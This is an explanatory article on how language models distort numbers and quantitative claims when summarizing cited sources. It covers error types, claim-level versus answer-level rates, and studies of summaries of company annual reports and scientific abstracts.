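# How language models distort numbers and quantitative claims when summarizing cited sources

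## What counts as distorting a number from a source

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing text, using what it has learned from a very large body of writing about which continuations are likely. People use these models to summarize company reports, scientific papers, clinical trials and news. The summary usually names the original document, called the source here, and repeats some of its figures. A reader who does not open the source has to rely on the figures as they appear in the summary.

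A model can distort a number from a source by changing it, by attaching it to the wrong thing, or by dropping the group, year or condition that gave it its meaning. Comparing digits catches only the first kind of error. To catch the others, one has to compare whole quantitative claims, which are statements that give a value together with what it measures, in whom or what, when and under which conditions.

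### The parts of a quantitative claim

In an invented 2024 trial, 240 adults over 65 took either a drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), with 120 in each group. Side effects were reported by 36 people on the drug (30%) and 24 on the placebo (20%). The table changes one part of this finding at a time.

| Part | In the source | With that part changed |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 30% | "35% of those on the drug reported side effects" |
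| Unit | percent | "30 people on the drug reported side effects" |
| Quantity measured | reported side effects | "30% of those on the drug stopped taking it" |
| Denominator | the 120 people on the drug | "30% of all 240 participants had side effects on the drug" |
| Population | adults over 65 | "30% of adults on the drug reported side effects" |
| Period | 2024 | "In 2023, 30% of those on the drug reported side effects" |
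| Comparison | 20% on placebo | "30% reported side effects, up from 20% before treatment" |
| Stated certainty | a difference in one trial | "The drug gives side effects to 10 more people in every 100" |

The 35% is a value error: it differs from the source by more than rounding, conversion or calculation can explain. In the other rows the digits are all correct, or follow from correct ones. "30 people", "stopped taking it", "all 240 participants", "in 2023" and "before treatment" are context mismatches, because each ties a number from the source to a different quantity, group or period. The sentences about adults in general and about people in every 100 are scope errors, since they cover more cases than the trial did. Finer divisions exist, among them a four-type scheme for numeric errors in summaries of annual reports and the nine categories of faulty citation in Liu, Zhou and colleagues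 (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*

*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), which proposes recording biomedical findings as structured data, breaks claims down in much the same way. Its basic unit is one estimate of one property, in one group, against one comparator, at one point in time. If the invented trial had counted side effects after four weeks and again after twelve, those would be separate units, and moving a percentage from one to the other would be an error even if no digit changed.

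Denominators need particular care, because the 36 people who reported side effects on the drug make up 30% of those on the drug, 15% of all participants and 60% of everyone who reported side effects. "60% of those with side effects were on the drug" is correct, but the similarly worded "60% of those on the drug had side effects" doubles the true rate.

Comparisons are just as slippery. Three descriptions of the gap between the groups are all faithful:

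- "10 percentage points more", because 30 − 20 = 10.
- "50% more", because the extra 10 points are half of the placebo group's 20.
- "12 more people", because 36 − 24 = 12. This one is a fair comparison only because the groups are the same size.

It is wrong to say that "10% more" people reported side effects on the drug than on placebo. Ten percent more than the placebo group's 20% is 22%, or about 26 people out of 120, but 36 people on the drug reported side effects. Some writers use "10% more" loosely to mean 10 percentage points more, but a reader can't tell which is meant. Confusing odds with probability causes a similar error. The odds of side effects were 36 to 84 on the drug and 24 to 96 on placebo, so they were 71% higher on the drug, yet people on the drug were only 50% more likely to report side effects.

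With groups of 120, the difference in side effects is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points, which includes zero. A careful trial report would describe the extra side effects as possible. A summary that presents them as an established effect of the drug changes the claim without altering any figures.

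### Legitimate changes

A summary has to be free to restate numbers in equivalent forms. It can write "three in ten" as 30%, or a daily dose of 500 milligrams in the trial report as 0.5 grams. Rounding is less clear-cut. If a summary describes 36 of 120 people as "about a third", it implies 40 people. Whether that counts as a distortion depends on a tolerance that anyone counting errors has to set beforehand.

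A summary may also give the result of correct arithmetic, even if the source doesn't state it. For example, it may say that 25% of all participants reported side effects, since 36 and 24 make 60 out of 240 people. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule in *AgenticFinBench*. They tested AI agents (models that search and use tools over many steps) on 230 real requests for financial analysis, and had an AI auditor compare each claim with the material the agent had retrieved. The auditor checks the entity, metric, value, unit, period and qualifiers, and accepts a calculated figure only if its inputs appear in that material.

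A correct calculation can still distort a source if it relies on an assumption the source doesn't support. The arithmetic in "If a million older people took the drug, 100,000 more would report side effects" is correct, but the claim assumes that a million people elsewhere would respond exactly as the 120 trial participants did, which the trial did not establish.

### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness means agreement with the source, whether or not the source is right. In *AgenticFinBench*, one agent's answer about a chapter of Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor* put average inflation between 1915 and 1970 at roughly 3%. The answer was faithful because the agent had retrieved somebody's reading notes, which gave that figure. It was still wrong, because the book gives a historical average of about 2.5% and uses 3% as an assumption about the future. Another agent's answer was correct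 but unfaithful. It explained that the cost of capital covers both lenders' interest and investors' required returns, but nothing the agent had retrieved contained that definition.

Researchers define hallucination differently. The broad definition covers anything the source does not support. Zhou and colleagues count a claim only if the retrieved material fails to support it and outside evidence refutes it. If they had flagged every unsupported claim, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims, depending on the system, would have been true.

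Faithfulness is the more useful standard for a summary that cites a document. A reader who follows the citation expects to find the figure there, and a checker can compare the summary with the document without further research.

### How a model writes a number

A model produces text in tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model calculates again.

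Suppose that text includes the trial report, and the summary has reached "side effects on the drug affected". The model should give most of the probability to "30", but it will give some to "20" and "36", which appear near the same words in the report. After "10", it chooses the same way between "%" and "percentage points". Copying the figure is the most likely outcome, and in a capable model it may be very likely, but no step in this process looks the figure up and copies it.

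Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), makes a model more likely to report the right number. Software first finds relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input, so that the model has the right number available and need not rely on what it absorbed in training. In the usual set-up, as *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) describes it, developers instruct the model to rely only on the retrieved documents. The instruction makes the model more likely to do so but does not guarantee it. Standard RAG also does not show which document a statement came from unless developers add a mechanism for it.

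Models can misstate a number even when they have retrieved the source. In *AgenticFinBench*, the model Kimi K3 had retrieved a report that showed shares in the toymaker Pop Mart down 18% for the year, along with a later closing price that implied a fall of about 17%. Its answer gave a rise of 16.6%, which is nearly the right size but has the wrong sign.

### Counting wrong claims and counting wrong answers

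A claim-level rate is the share of individual claims that are wrong, while an answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for eight question-answering systems with retrieval. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained hallucinated claims, depending on the system and the body of law. The models were from an older generation, the newest being GPT-5, but the distinction between the two rates applies to any model. In the table, the legal figures are for questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the financial figures come from *AgenticFinBench*.

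| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Law: GPT-4 with E5 retrieval | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| Finance: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 41.7% |
| Finance: DuMate | 38.7 | 2.38% | 41.7% |

Within each pair, the answer-level rates are identical, but the claim-level rates differ by a factor of two or nearly four. Long answers offer more chances for error. In the distribution that Das and colleagues publish, the GPT-5 system had half the claim-level rate of the GPT-4 system but made more hallucinated claims over 149 answers, 51 compared with 33, in both cases spread over 30 answers.

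The share of claims that are wrong doesn't determine the share of answers that contain an error, because answers vary in length and errors cluster. If each claim were wrong independently with probability *p*, an answer with *n* claims would contain an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, that is about 10% for ten claims and 63% for a hundred. For the two financial systems, the formula with their average answer lengths predicts about 55% and 61%, but the actual rate for both was 41.7%. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of questions about supplied documents, found this clustering. Only 12 of 40 answers contained a hallucination, but those answers averaged 1.5 hallucinations with ChatGPT, 3 with NotebookLM and 4 with Gemini.

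Longer answers can therefore make a system look worse even when its accuracy per claim is unchanged. Zhou and colleagues sorted Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim (refuted or impossible to verify) rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. The share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% in all four groups.

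### How often people get it wrong

People also misreport sources, and this is best documented in medicine. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies that checked whether the references cited in medical papers supported the statements attached to them. It estimated error rates of 25.4% overall, 11.9% for major errors, where the source does not support the statement at all, and 11.5% for minor errors.

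That 25.4% is mostly errors per reference, and a paper cites the average reference about 1.7 times, so one reference can produce more than one error. The figure also counts indirect citations, which cite a review article instead of the original research, as minor errors. Without them, it falls to 21.5%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, objected that errors divided by references is not a true percentage. Mogull instead divided errors by quotations (single statements that cite a source), left out indirect citations, and found a rate of 14.5% across 15 studies.

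Baethge and Jergas, who also wrote the original review, later adopted the same denominator. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) covered 46 studies and 32,074 quotations and found 16.9% of the quotations wrong, 8.0% in a major way and 7.8% in a minor way. The 28 studies from the original review, recalculated per quotation, give 17.0%. The apparent fall from a quarter to a sixth therefore comes from the change of denominator, and the new review found no improvement over four decades. The new figure is itself uncertain because Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 studies, which averaged 12.7%, against 21.5% for the rest.

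These rates cover all kinds of cited statements, so they are a loose baseline for numbers. The "minor" category also includes errors that matter a good deal here. One standard example is a context mismatch: "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Mogull lists another, a scope error in which a finding about breast cancer became a finding about cancer.

Researchers who copy trial results into a systematic review are a closer human counterpart to a model copying figures. A systematic review gathers the trials on a question and often pools their results in meta-analyses. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 201 such reviews against the original sources and could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of 10,386 trials. These errors affected 66.8% of the 829 meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews,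 just as error rates are higher when counted per answer than per claim.

About half of the 1,762 faulty entries behind that 17.0% were numerical errors, which affected roughly 8% of all trials. In another 30% of the entries, the outcome was so loosely defined that nobody could tell where the figures came from. One numerical error put 482 people with heart failure in a treatment group that had 68; 482 was the number of people in the same trial who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. When Xu and colleagues reran 288 meta-analyses with corrected data, the effect changed direction in 10 of them, and 19 gained or lost statistical significance.

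## Wrong numbers in summaries of company annual reports

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The management commentary section explains the year's results. In a random sample of 1,000 filings, this section averaged about 17,600 words and 488 numbers, many of them in tables. A model that condenses it to a page has to choose perhaps a dozen of those numbers and match each to the right item, division and year.

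*Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models got numbers wrong when summarizing company annual reports. The models it tested date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date. The study is still useful because a person checked every number in a sample of summaries against the reports.

### The 2024 hand count

Cao and colleagues asked five models to summarize the commentary from those 1,000 filings. Two performed poorly. GPT-3.5 included no numbers in 831 of its summaries, and Cohere's model failed to produce a summary for 46.7% of the filings. The other three models were Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4. Claude 2.1 included an average of 11.6 numbers in 230 words, while GPT-4 included 5.8 in 422 words.

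The lead author then checked the summaries of 20 reports per model. For each number, the author extracted every sentence in the filing that contained it, in any format, and checked whether any of them used it in the same way. If none did, the author searched the whole filing. The researchers had tried to automate this with GPT-4, but it could not judge the statements accurately. The author sorted unsupported numbers into four categories.

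| Type | What goes wrong | In the summary | In the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | Nothing in the filing corresponds to the number | Net income of $39 million in 2018 and $33 million in 2017 | No source |
| Arithmetic error | The model calculates wrongly from real figures | $600 million in unsecured term loans | Loans of $300 million and $250 million, which make $550 million |
| Rounding error | The model rounds a real figure wrongly | A $144 million impairment (write-down) of intangible assets | A table entry that does not round to $144 million |
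| Context mismatch | The number is real but describes something else | $75 million of debt | $75 million of profit |

The first three types are value errors. The context mismatch example is an illustration from the paper's text, because the real case the paper prints is doubtful. In that case, the summary put marketplace subscriptions at 89% of 2018 revenue. According to the filing, they were 89% of revenue "in both 2018 and 2017". The summary left out 2017, but its figure for 2018 was correct.

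The four types do not cover scope errors, and some lost qualifiers are easy to overlook. Cao and colleagues scored pairs of sentences by the words they share to show how closely summaries copy filings. In one high-scoring pair, an oil company's projected $2.9 billion of "E&P capital and exploratory expenditures" (E&P is exploration and production) becomes $2.9 billion of capital expenditures. In another, $374.7 million of net earnings from continuing operations becomes $374.7 million of net earnings. Total net earnings also include results from businesses that a company has sold or is closing, so the two amounts can differ. The paper presents both pairs as near-verbatim copying and does not identify the lost qualifiers as errors.

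### How many numbers were wrong

The published error rates for numbers were 6.48% for Claude 2.0, 3.97% for Claude 2.1 and 5.74% for GPT-4. The paper gives only percentages, so the table shows reconstructed whole-number counts that match them and are plausible for 20 summaries per model.

| | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers checked | 247 | 252 | 122 |
| Fabricated numbers | 2 (0.81%) | 2 (0.79%) | 0 |
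| Arithmetic errors | 3 (1.21%) | 1 (0.40%) | 0 |
| Rounding errors | 1 (0.40%) | 3 (1.19%) | 2 (1.64%) |
| Context mismatches | 6 (2.43%) | 4 (1.59%) | 4 (3.28%) |
| Sum of the four types | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Published total | 16 (6.48%) | 10 (3.97%) | 7 (5.74%) |

Context mismatch was the most common type of error for each model. Across all three models, it accounted for 14 of the 28 categorized errors, and value errors made up the other 14. Comparing only the digits would therefore have missed about half of the errors.

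The error categories don't add up to the reported totals for two of the models. They sum to 4.85% for Claude 2.0 and 4.92% for GPT-4, which leaves four of Claude 2.0's errors and one of GPT-4's without a type. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so Claude 2.0's true error rate could be either the sum of its categories or the reported total.

The counts are also too small to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7% for Claude 2.1 and from about 3% to 11% for GPT-4, and clustering of errors within summaries would widen both. Nobody repeated the annotation, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed, though the 89% case suggests at least one disagreement. The data support an estimate of roughly one wrong number in 20, but not a much more precise one.

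### From wrong numbers to wrong summaries

One wrong number in 20 sounds tolerable until one asks how many summaries are free of errors. The earlier formula for independent errors gives an estimate. For Claude 2.1, with 3.97% of numbers wrong and 11.56 numbers per summary:

1 − (1 − 0.0397)^11.56 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of Claude 2.1's summaries would contain at least one wrong number. The same calculation gives 29% for GPT-4 and 52% for Claude 2.0, or 42% if Claude 2.0's lower error rate is the correct one. Although GPT-4 has a higher error rate per number than Claude 2.1, fewer of its summaries would contain an error because it wrote half as many numbers.

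The 37% figure is probably somewhat too high, because errors tend to cluster in the same summaries. Ten errors in 20 summaries could affect anywhere from one summary (5%) to ten (50%). Cao and colleagues do not report how the errors were distributed.

### Numbers that do not appear in the filing

Automatically searching the filing for each number in a summary would have been a poor way to find errors in these summaries, because most of the numbers absent from the filing were legitimate. About 24% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries, and 8% in GPT-4's, did not appear in the filing. In the hand-checked sample for Claude 2.0, 86% of the numbers absent from the filing came from simple operations such as rounding, subtracting one year's figure from another's or calculating a rate of change.

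Changing units has the same effect. The filing behind the term-loan example reports amounts in thousands, so it prints a credit line as $750,000. The summary correctly gave $750 million, so a search for the printed figure would miss it.

A search would thus have flagged about six times as many of Claude 2.1's numbers as were wrong. It would also have missed every context mismatch, since those numbers do occur in the filing. With nearly 500 numbers in the source, an invented figure also has some chance of matching one by accident.

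### Asking for more numbers, or for more care

About 62% of the numbers in the filings appeared only in tables, but these made up 8% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries and 5% in GPT-4's. One plausible reason is that the meaning of a number in a table depends on its row, its column heading and often a note about units, while a number in a sentence is explained by the words around it. Cao and colleagues tried four other prompts to get GPT-4 to use more numbers, particularly from tables.

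| Request to GPT-4 | Numbers per summary | Found only in tables | Not in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the report | 5.8 | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Include specific numbers | 14.3 | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| Include numbers from the tables | 9.4 | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Include both | 18.9 | 6.9% | 16.9% |
| Work step by step | 11.3 | 19.5% | 8.9% |

Summaries contained more numbers when the prompt asked for them. But when the prompt asked for table numbers alone, the share of numbers that came from tables fell to 2.1%. That is probably 2 numbers out of 94, since the figures for the four new prompts fit samples of only ten summaries each. The step-by-step prompt did much better, with about 22 out of 113 numbers coming from tables.

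That last prompt told the model to read the whole report, look at the tables, use only stated values or verified calculations, round correctly and keep each number's context. In a hand check of ten summaries per model, it greatly reduced GPT-4's errors but not Claude 2.1's. At GPT-4's usual error rate, the 113 numbers checked would contain six or seven errors, so the improvement is based on only a few cases. The prompt also combined several instructions, so it is unclear from this test which of them helped.

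Cao and colleagues did not report error rates for the other three prompts. If GPT-4's error rate per number had stayed at 5.74%, an increase from 5.8 to 18.9 numbers per summary would have raised the expected share of summaries with at least one error from 29% to 67%.

### An explanation from older summarizers

Wrong quantities were a known problem before these models existed, and a 2020 system called HERMAN tried to filter them out of news summaries. White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, looked for a cause inside the summarizers of that time. In those summarizers, an encoder turned the source text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder wrote the summary from them. If the vectors did not preserve a quantity, the decoder would have to guess it.

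White probed the encoders of eight summarizers, including versions of BART, T5 and Pegasus. Probing leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a small separate network to recover a value from the encoder's output, such as 0.103 for the text "10.3%". The six tasks covered percentages, basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), large amounts such as "15.3 billion", ranges, sums and units. For comparison, White ran the same tests on random vectors and on BERT, a general language model not trained to summarize.

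Vectors from all eight encoders beat random ones at basis points and addition, but T5's did worse than random ones at percentages up to 99.9. On those percentages, the probe's typical error was 11.7 with T5's vectors, 9.4 with random ones, 5.6 with BERT's and 4.6 with those from ProphetNet, another summarizer. With vectors from one version of BART, the probe identified 99% of units when the accompanying numbers were below 100, but only 44% when they ran up to 999.9.

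White concluded that weak encoding contributes to invented quantities, but did not test whether the summarizers with the worst vectors also wrote the most wrong numbers. White left confirmation to further research. No follow-up seems to have repeated the tests on later models. Outsiders cannot run them on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, because probing requires access to a model's internal vectors.

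The 2024 count fits the explanation poorly. If the models represented quantities poorly, their errors should contain wrong digits, but half of the classified errors had the right digits in the wrong place. The same models also converted units and calculated differences correctly most of the time.

### Counts from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the number-by-number hand count on current models. Three studies from 2026 measured related things: *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer), *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) and *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu). The first two tested question answering, not summaries. Their rates are not comparable with each other or with the 2024 figures.

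| Study | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spörer | Claims the report does not support, excluding real numbers with a wrong label or year | Claims in answers | 0.08% to 13.0% across 20 models; about 2.8% for people |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answers with a factual error or contradiction of any kind | 2,500 answers for each of three tasks | 15%, 29% and 24% for GPT-5 with web search; 0.7%, 2.5% and 1.6% for experts |
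| Li and Liu | Summaries with an invented sum of money | 240 summaries | 5.4% for a small general model; 82.5% and 90.8% after training on finance |

Spörer asked six questions about each of 495 annual reports, including questions about revenue, cash flow and business segments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of unsupported claims, 0.08%, but only 76.6% of its answers were correct and complete. Part of the difference comes from the grading rules, which counted an answer as incorrect but not as a hallucination if the model took a real number from a table and gave it the wrong label or year. The 0.08% therefore excludes the kind of error that was most common in 2024.

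The study does not give a separate rate for those mismatches, because the incorrect answers also include incomplete ones. In a typical case it describes, a division's figures are reported as the whole company's. This mistake is easy to make when a table is in a subsection about one division, and the human annotators made it too. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy at 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for humans, but it also graded most of the models, including itself. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the best combination of accuracy (83.5%) and unsupported claims (0.13%). The rates for models exclude questions where the search step failed to find the right passage.

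*Fin-RATE* uses 2,472 SEC filings from 43 companies. It has three tasks: answering from one passage, comparing companies, and following one company over several years. Jiang and colleagues gave 17 models the correct passages, so failed searches cannot explain the errors. GPT-5 with web search answered about 43% of questions correctly on each task. Many of its other answers were incomplete but factually sound. On the single-passage task, these made up 41% of all answers, while 15% contained a factual error. Errors were more common when the model had to combine passages.

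The benchmark has four classes for errors specific to finance:

- Precision: a small error in rounding or in percentage points.
- Units and scale: a wrong currency or unit, or a ratio in place of an amount.
- Period: a figure from the wrong year or quarter.
- Computation: the right inputs with the wrong formula or arithmetic.

Precision and computation errors are value errors, while period errors are context mismatches. Units errors can be either. Reading $750,000 in a table reported in thousands as three-quarters of a million dollars changes the value, while presenting a ratio as an amount changes what the number measures. Invented numbers have their own class, as do confusions between companies and between metrics.

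*Fin-RATE* gives an example of a context mismatch in a question about a company's revenue by region. The correct answer was 70% in 2022 and 65% in 2023, but the model swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise. Period errors made up about 5% of the error labels on multi-year questions, a higher share than on any other task. Misunderstanding the question was far more common, at 35%.

These results depend on three AI judges, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. All three were also among the models tested, although GPT-5 was tested in its web-search version. The judges' combined verdicts agreed with human verdicts about 89% to 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to show a large gap between models and experts, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a few points.

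### Training on financial text

Li and Liu found that extra training on financial documents can make a model's summaries much worse. They started with Mistral 7B, a small general model, and trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing. A second version received another 500 financial questions and answers and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both trained versions summarized 160 synthetic texts and 80 excerpts from real 10-K filings.

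The original model invented a sum of money in 5.4% of summaries. That figure looks like GPT-4's 5.74% from 2024, but it is a share of summaries, not of numbers. Training on financial writing raised the rate to 82.5%, and the calculation exercises came with a further rise to 90.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last figure, which conflicts with its results.)

When a source text contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented one in 0.8% of cases, and the trained versions did so in 90% to 100%. Some amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", appeared repeatedly in summaries of unrelated texts. The trained models had apparently learned to include such amounts in financial summaries whether or not the source contained them.

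The second version had also seen more examples, so Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate was 64.6%, which suggests that the type of training mattered more than the amount. The comparison is imperfect because that version often got stuck repeating a sentence, which left less room for invented amounts. The experiment also used one small, old model and mostly synthetic text, so its rates are weak evidence about current general-purpose models.

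*Fin-RATE* points to a related weakness in other finance-trained models. Fin-R1 scored highest of all 17 models on single passages, at 57.5%, but answered only 3.3% of the company comparisons correctly. As a group, the finance-trained models made fewer precision, unit and computation errors than general open models on the comparison and multi-year tasks, but they invented more content.

### Dropped conditions and repeated errors

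*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, gives more attention to scope errors. The researchers generated fictional financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures, and sorted the errors in models' summaries into ten types, including wrong numbers, confused dates, lost qualifiers and over-generalization. In their example of over-generalization, the source reports that adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A summary that says only that adoption rose 12% has the right number but applies it to everyone.

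Pawar and colleagues tested ways to detect errors without using the source and did not report an error rate for summaries. They had models write ten summaries of each text, and in 99% of the cases with an error, software judged all ten to have the same meaning. The software measured overall similarity, though, so summaries that differed in a single figure could still have counted as the same. A similar second summary is therefore weak evidence that the numbers are right.

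## Summaries of scientific papers that drop the numbers and widen the claim

In a 26-week trial, researchers gave the diabetes drug dulaglutide to young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams controlled blood sugar better than a placebo, whether or not patients also took metformin or insulin, and had no effect on body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in these patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

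Widening the claim is a scope error, like the ones in financial summaries, but these summaries also drop the numbers. The result is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, so readers have no figure to check against the source.

The example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which measured how often models broaden scientific claims.

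### How the test worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models wrote 4,300 of them from 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from four multidisciplinary or psychology journals, such as *Nature* and *Science*. They wrote the other 600 from 100 full-length clinical articles. Four of the models were already old at the time, and the researchers tested the six newer ones in March 2025. All ten are now well behind the current generation.

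The researchers tried three prompts on the abstracts. The simple prompt asked for a summary, the systematic prompt also told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it "do not introduce any inaccuracies". They also varied the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable token. At 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. The researchers used 0 and 0.7 where they could set the temperature, and the chat website's undisclosed setting where they could not.

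Two coders then classified every abstract, article and summary as restricted or generalized. They counted a text as generalized if any of its claims about results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement (kappa) of 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

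For the older models, the paper breaks the changes down by type. The table gives totals across the paper's eight sets of 200 summaries (1,600 in all), and one summary can appear in several rows.

| Shift | In the abstract | In the summary | Shifts this way | Shifts the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a generic | Disinformation had detrimental effects on participants' climate beliefs (effect size −0.16) | Disinformation "significantly undermines" people's climate beliefs | 298 (18.6%) | 102 (6.4%) |
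| Past to present tense | Coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them | 259 (16.2%) | 80 (5.0%) |
| Description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet | The diet "should be considered" | 40 (2.5%) | 58 (3.6%) |

The most common shift overall was to generics, but tense changes were just as frequent with the accuracy prompt. The models dropped recommendations from summaries more often than they added them.

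Peters and Chin-Yee describe the first shift as a move from quantified claims to generics. In the invented trial from earlier, "30% of those on the drug reported side effects" would become "the drug causes side effects". But some of the 298 cases involved no number. For example, one abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and the summary changed "was" to "is". So 298 is an upper limit on how often this shift removed a figure.

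### Results by model

The researchers ran the newer models only on the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these already contained a generalized conclusion, so a model that summarized all 100 faithfully would score 20 in the table below.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
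| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Those percentages are differences from the original 20. The lowest is for DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 − 20), and the highest is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20). On the same measure, the Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%.

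The paper's abstract gives the 26–73% range in a sentence about models "explicitly prompted for accuracy". With that prompt, the three models scored 60% to 73%. The 26% came from the simple prompt, so the abstract puts the range in a slightly wrong context.

The denominator also lowers the rates because it includes the 20 abstracts that were already generalized and so could not become generalized when summarized. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the other 80 (89%), ChatGPT-4o 48 (60%), DeepSeek 29 (36%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14 (18%).

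Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to generalize more. They suggest that human raters may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers during training, but they did not test this. With the simple prompt, though, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 generalized less often than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. Claude's rate rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized texts as the originals, which weakens the claim that Claude's summaries did not differ from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result as not statistically significant (p = 0.064) and ChatGPT-4.5's as significant (p = 0.047), although the two models' counts differ by only one summary. They had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 to allow for multiple tests, and ChatGPT-4.5's result does not meet it. By that standard, five of the ten models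 generalized significantly more than the abstracts, one fewer than they report.

The problem was also largely confined to medical abstracts. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 made general claims, and subtracting the medical ones leaves 88 of the 100 from the other journals. Because most of these 100 abstracts were already general, the test could detect little broadening in their summaries. By the same subtraction, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them made general claims with the simple prompt, as did 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 86 of Claude 2's and 83 of LLaMA 2's.

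### Why "39 times more likely" is impossible

The paper reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions. If 20% of the abstracts contained them, the ratio could be at most 5, even if every summary did. For all 200 abstracts the figure was 54%, which puts the limit below 2.

The 39 is an odds ratio: the odds that a summary was generalized, divided by the odds that an abstract was. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 produced 89 generalized summaries and 11 restricted ones, so the odds were 89 ÷ 11, or about 8.1. For the abstracts, the odds were 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives about 32. The published figure differs because it comes from a regression that also accounts for the prompt, the temperature and repeated use of the same abstracts.

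The probabilities, 89% and 20%, differ by a factor of only 4.5. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, but exaggerates it when the event is common. If *p* is the starting probability and *R* the odds ratio, the new probability is *Rp* ÷ (1 − *p* + *Rp*). The table uses this formula to convert three of the paper's results. The conversions are approximate because the odds ratios come from a regression.

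| Comparison with abstracts | Odds ratio | Change in probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 2.0 | 54% to 70% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 9.0 | 20% to 69% | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 39 | 20% to 91% | 4.5 |

The first row appears in the paper as "twice as likely", which would take 54% to an impossible 108%.

### The comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that medical experts wrote for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more often than the articles themselves, but the models' summaries did. The odds of generalizing were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

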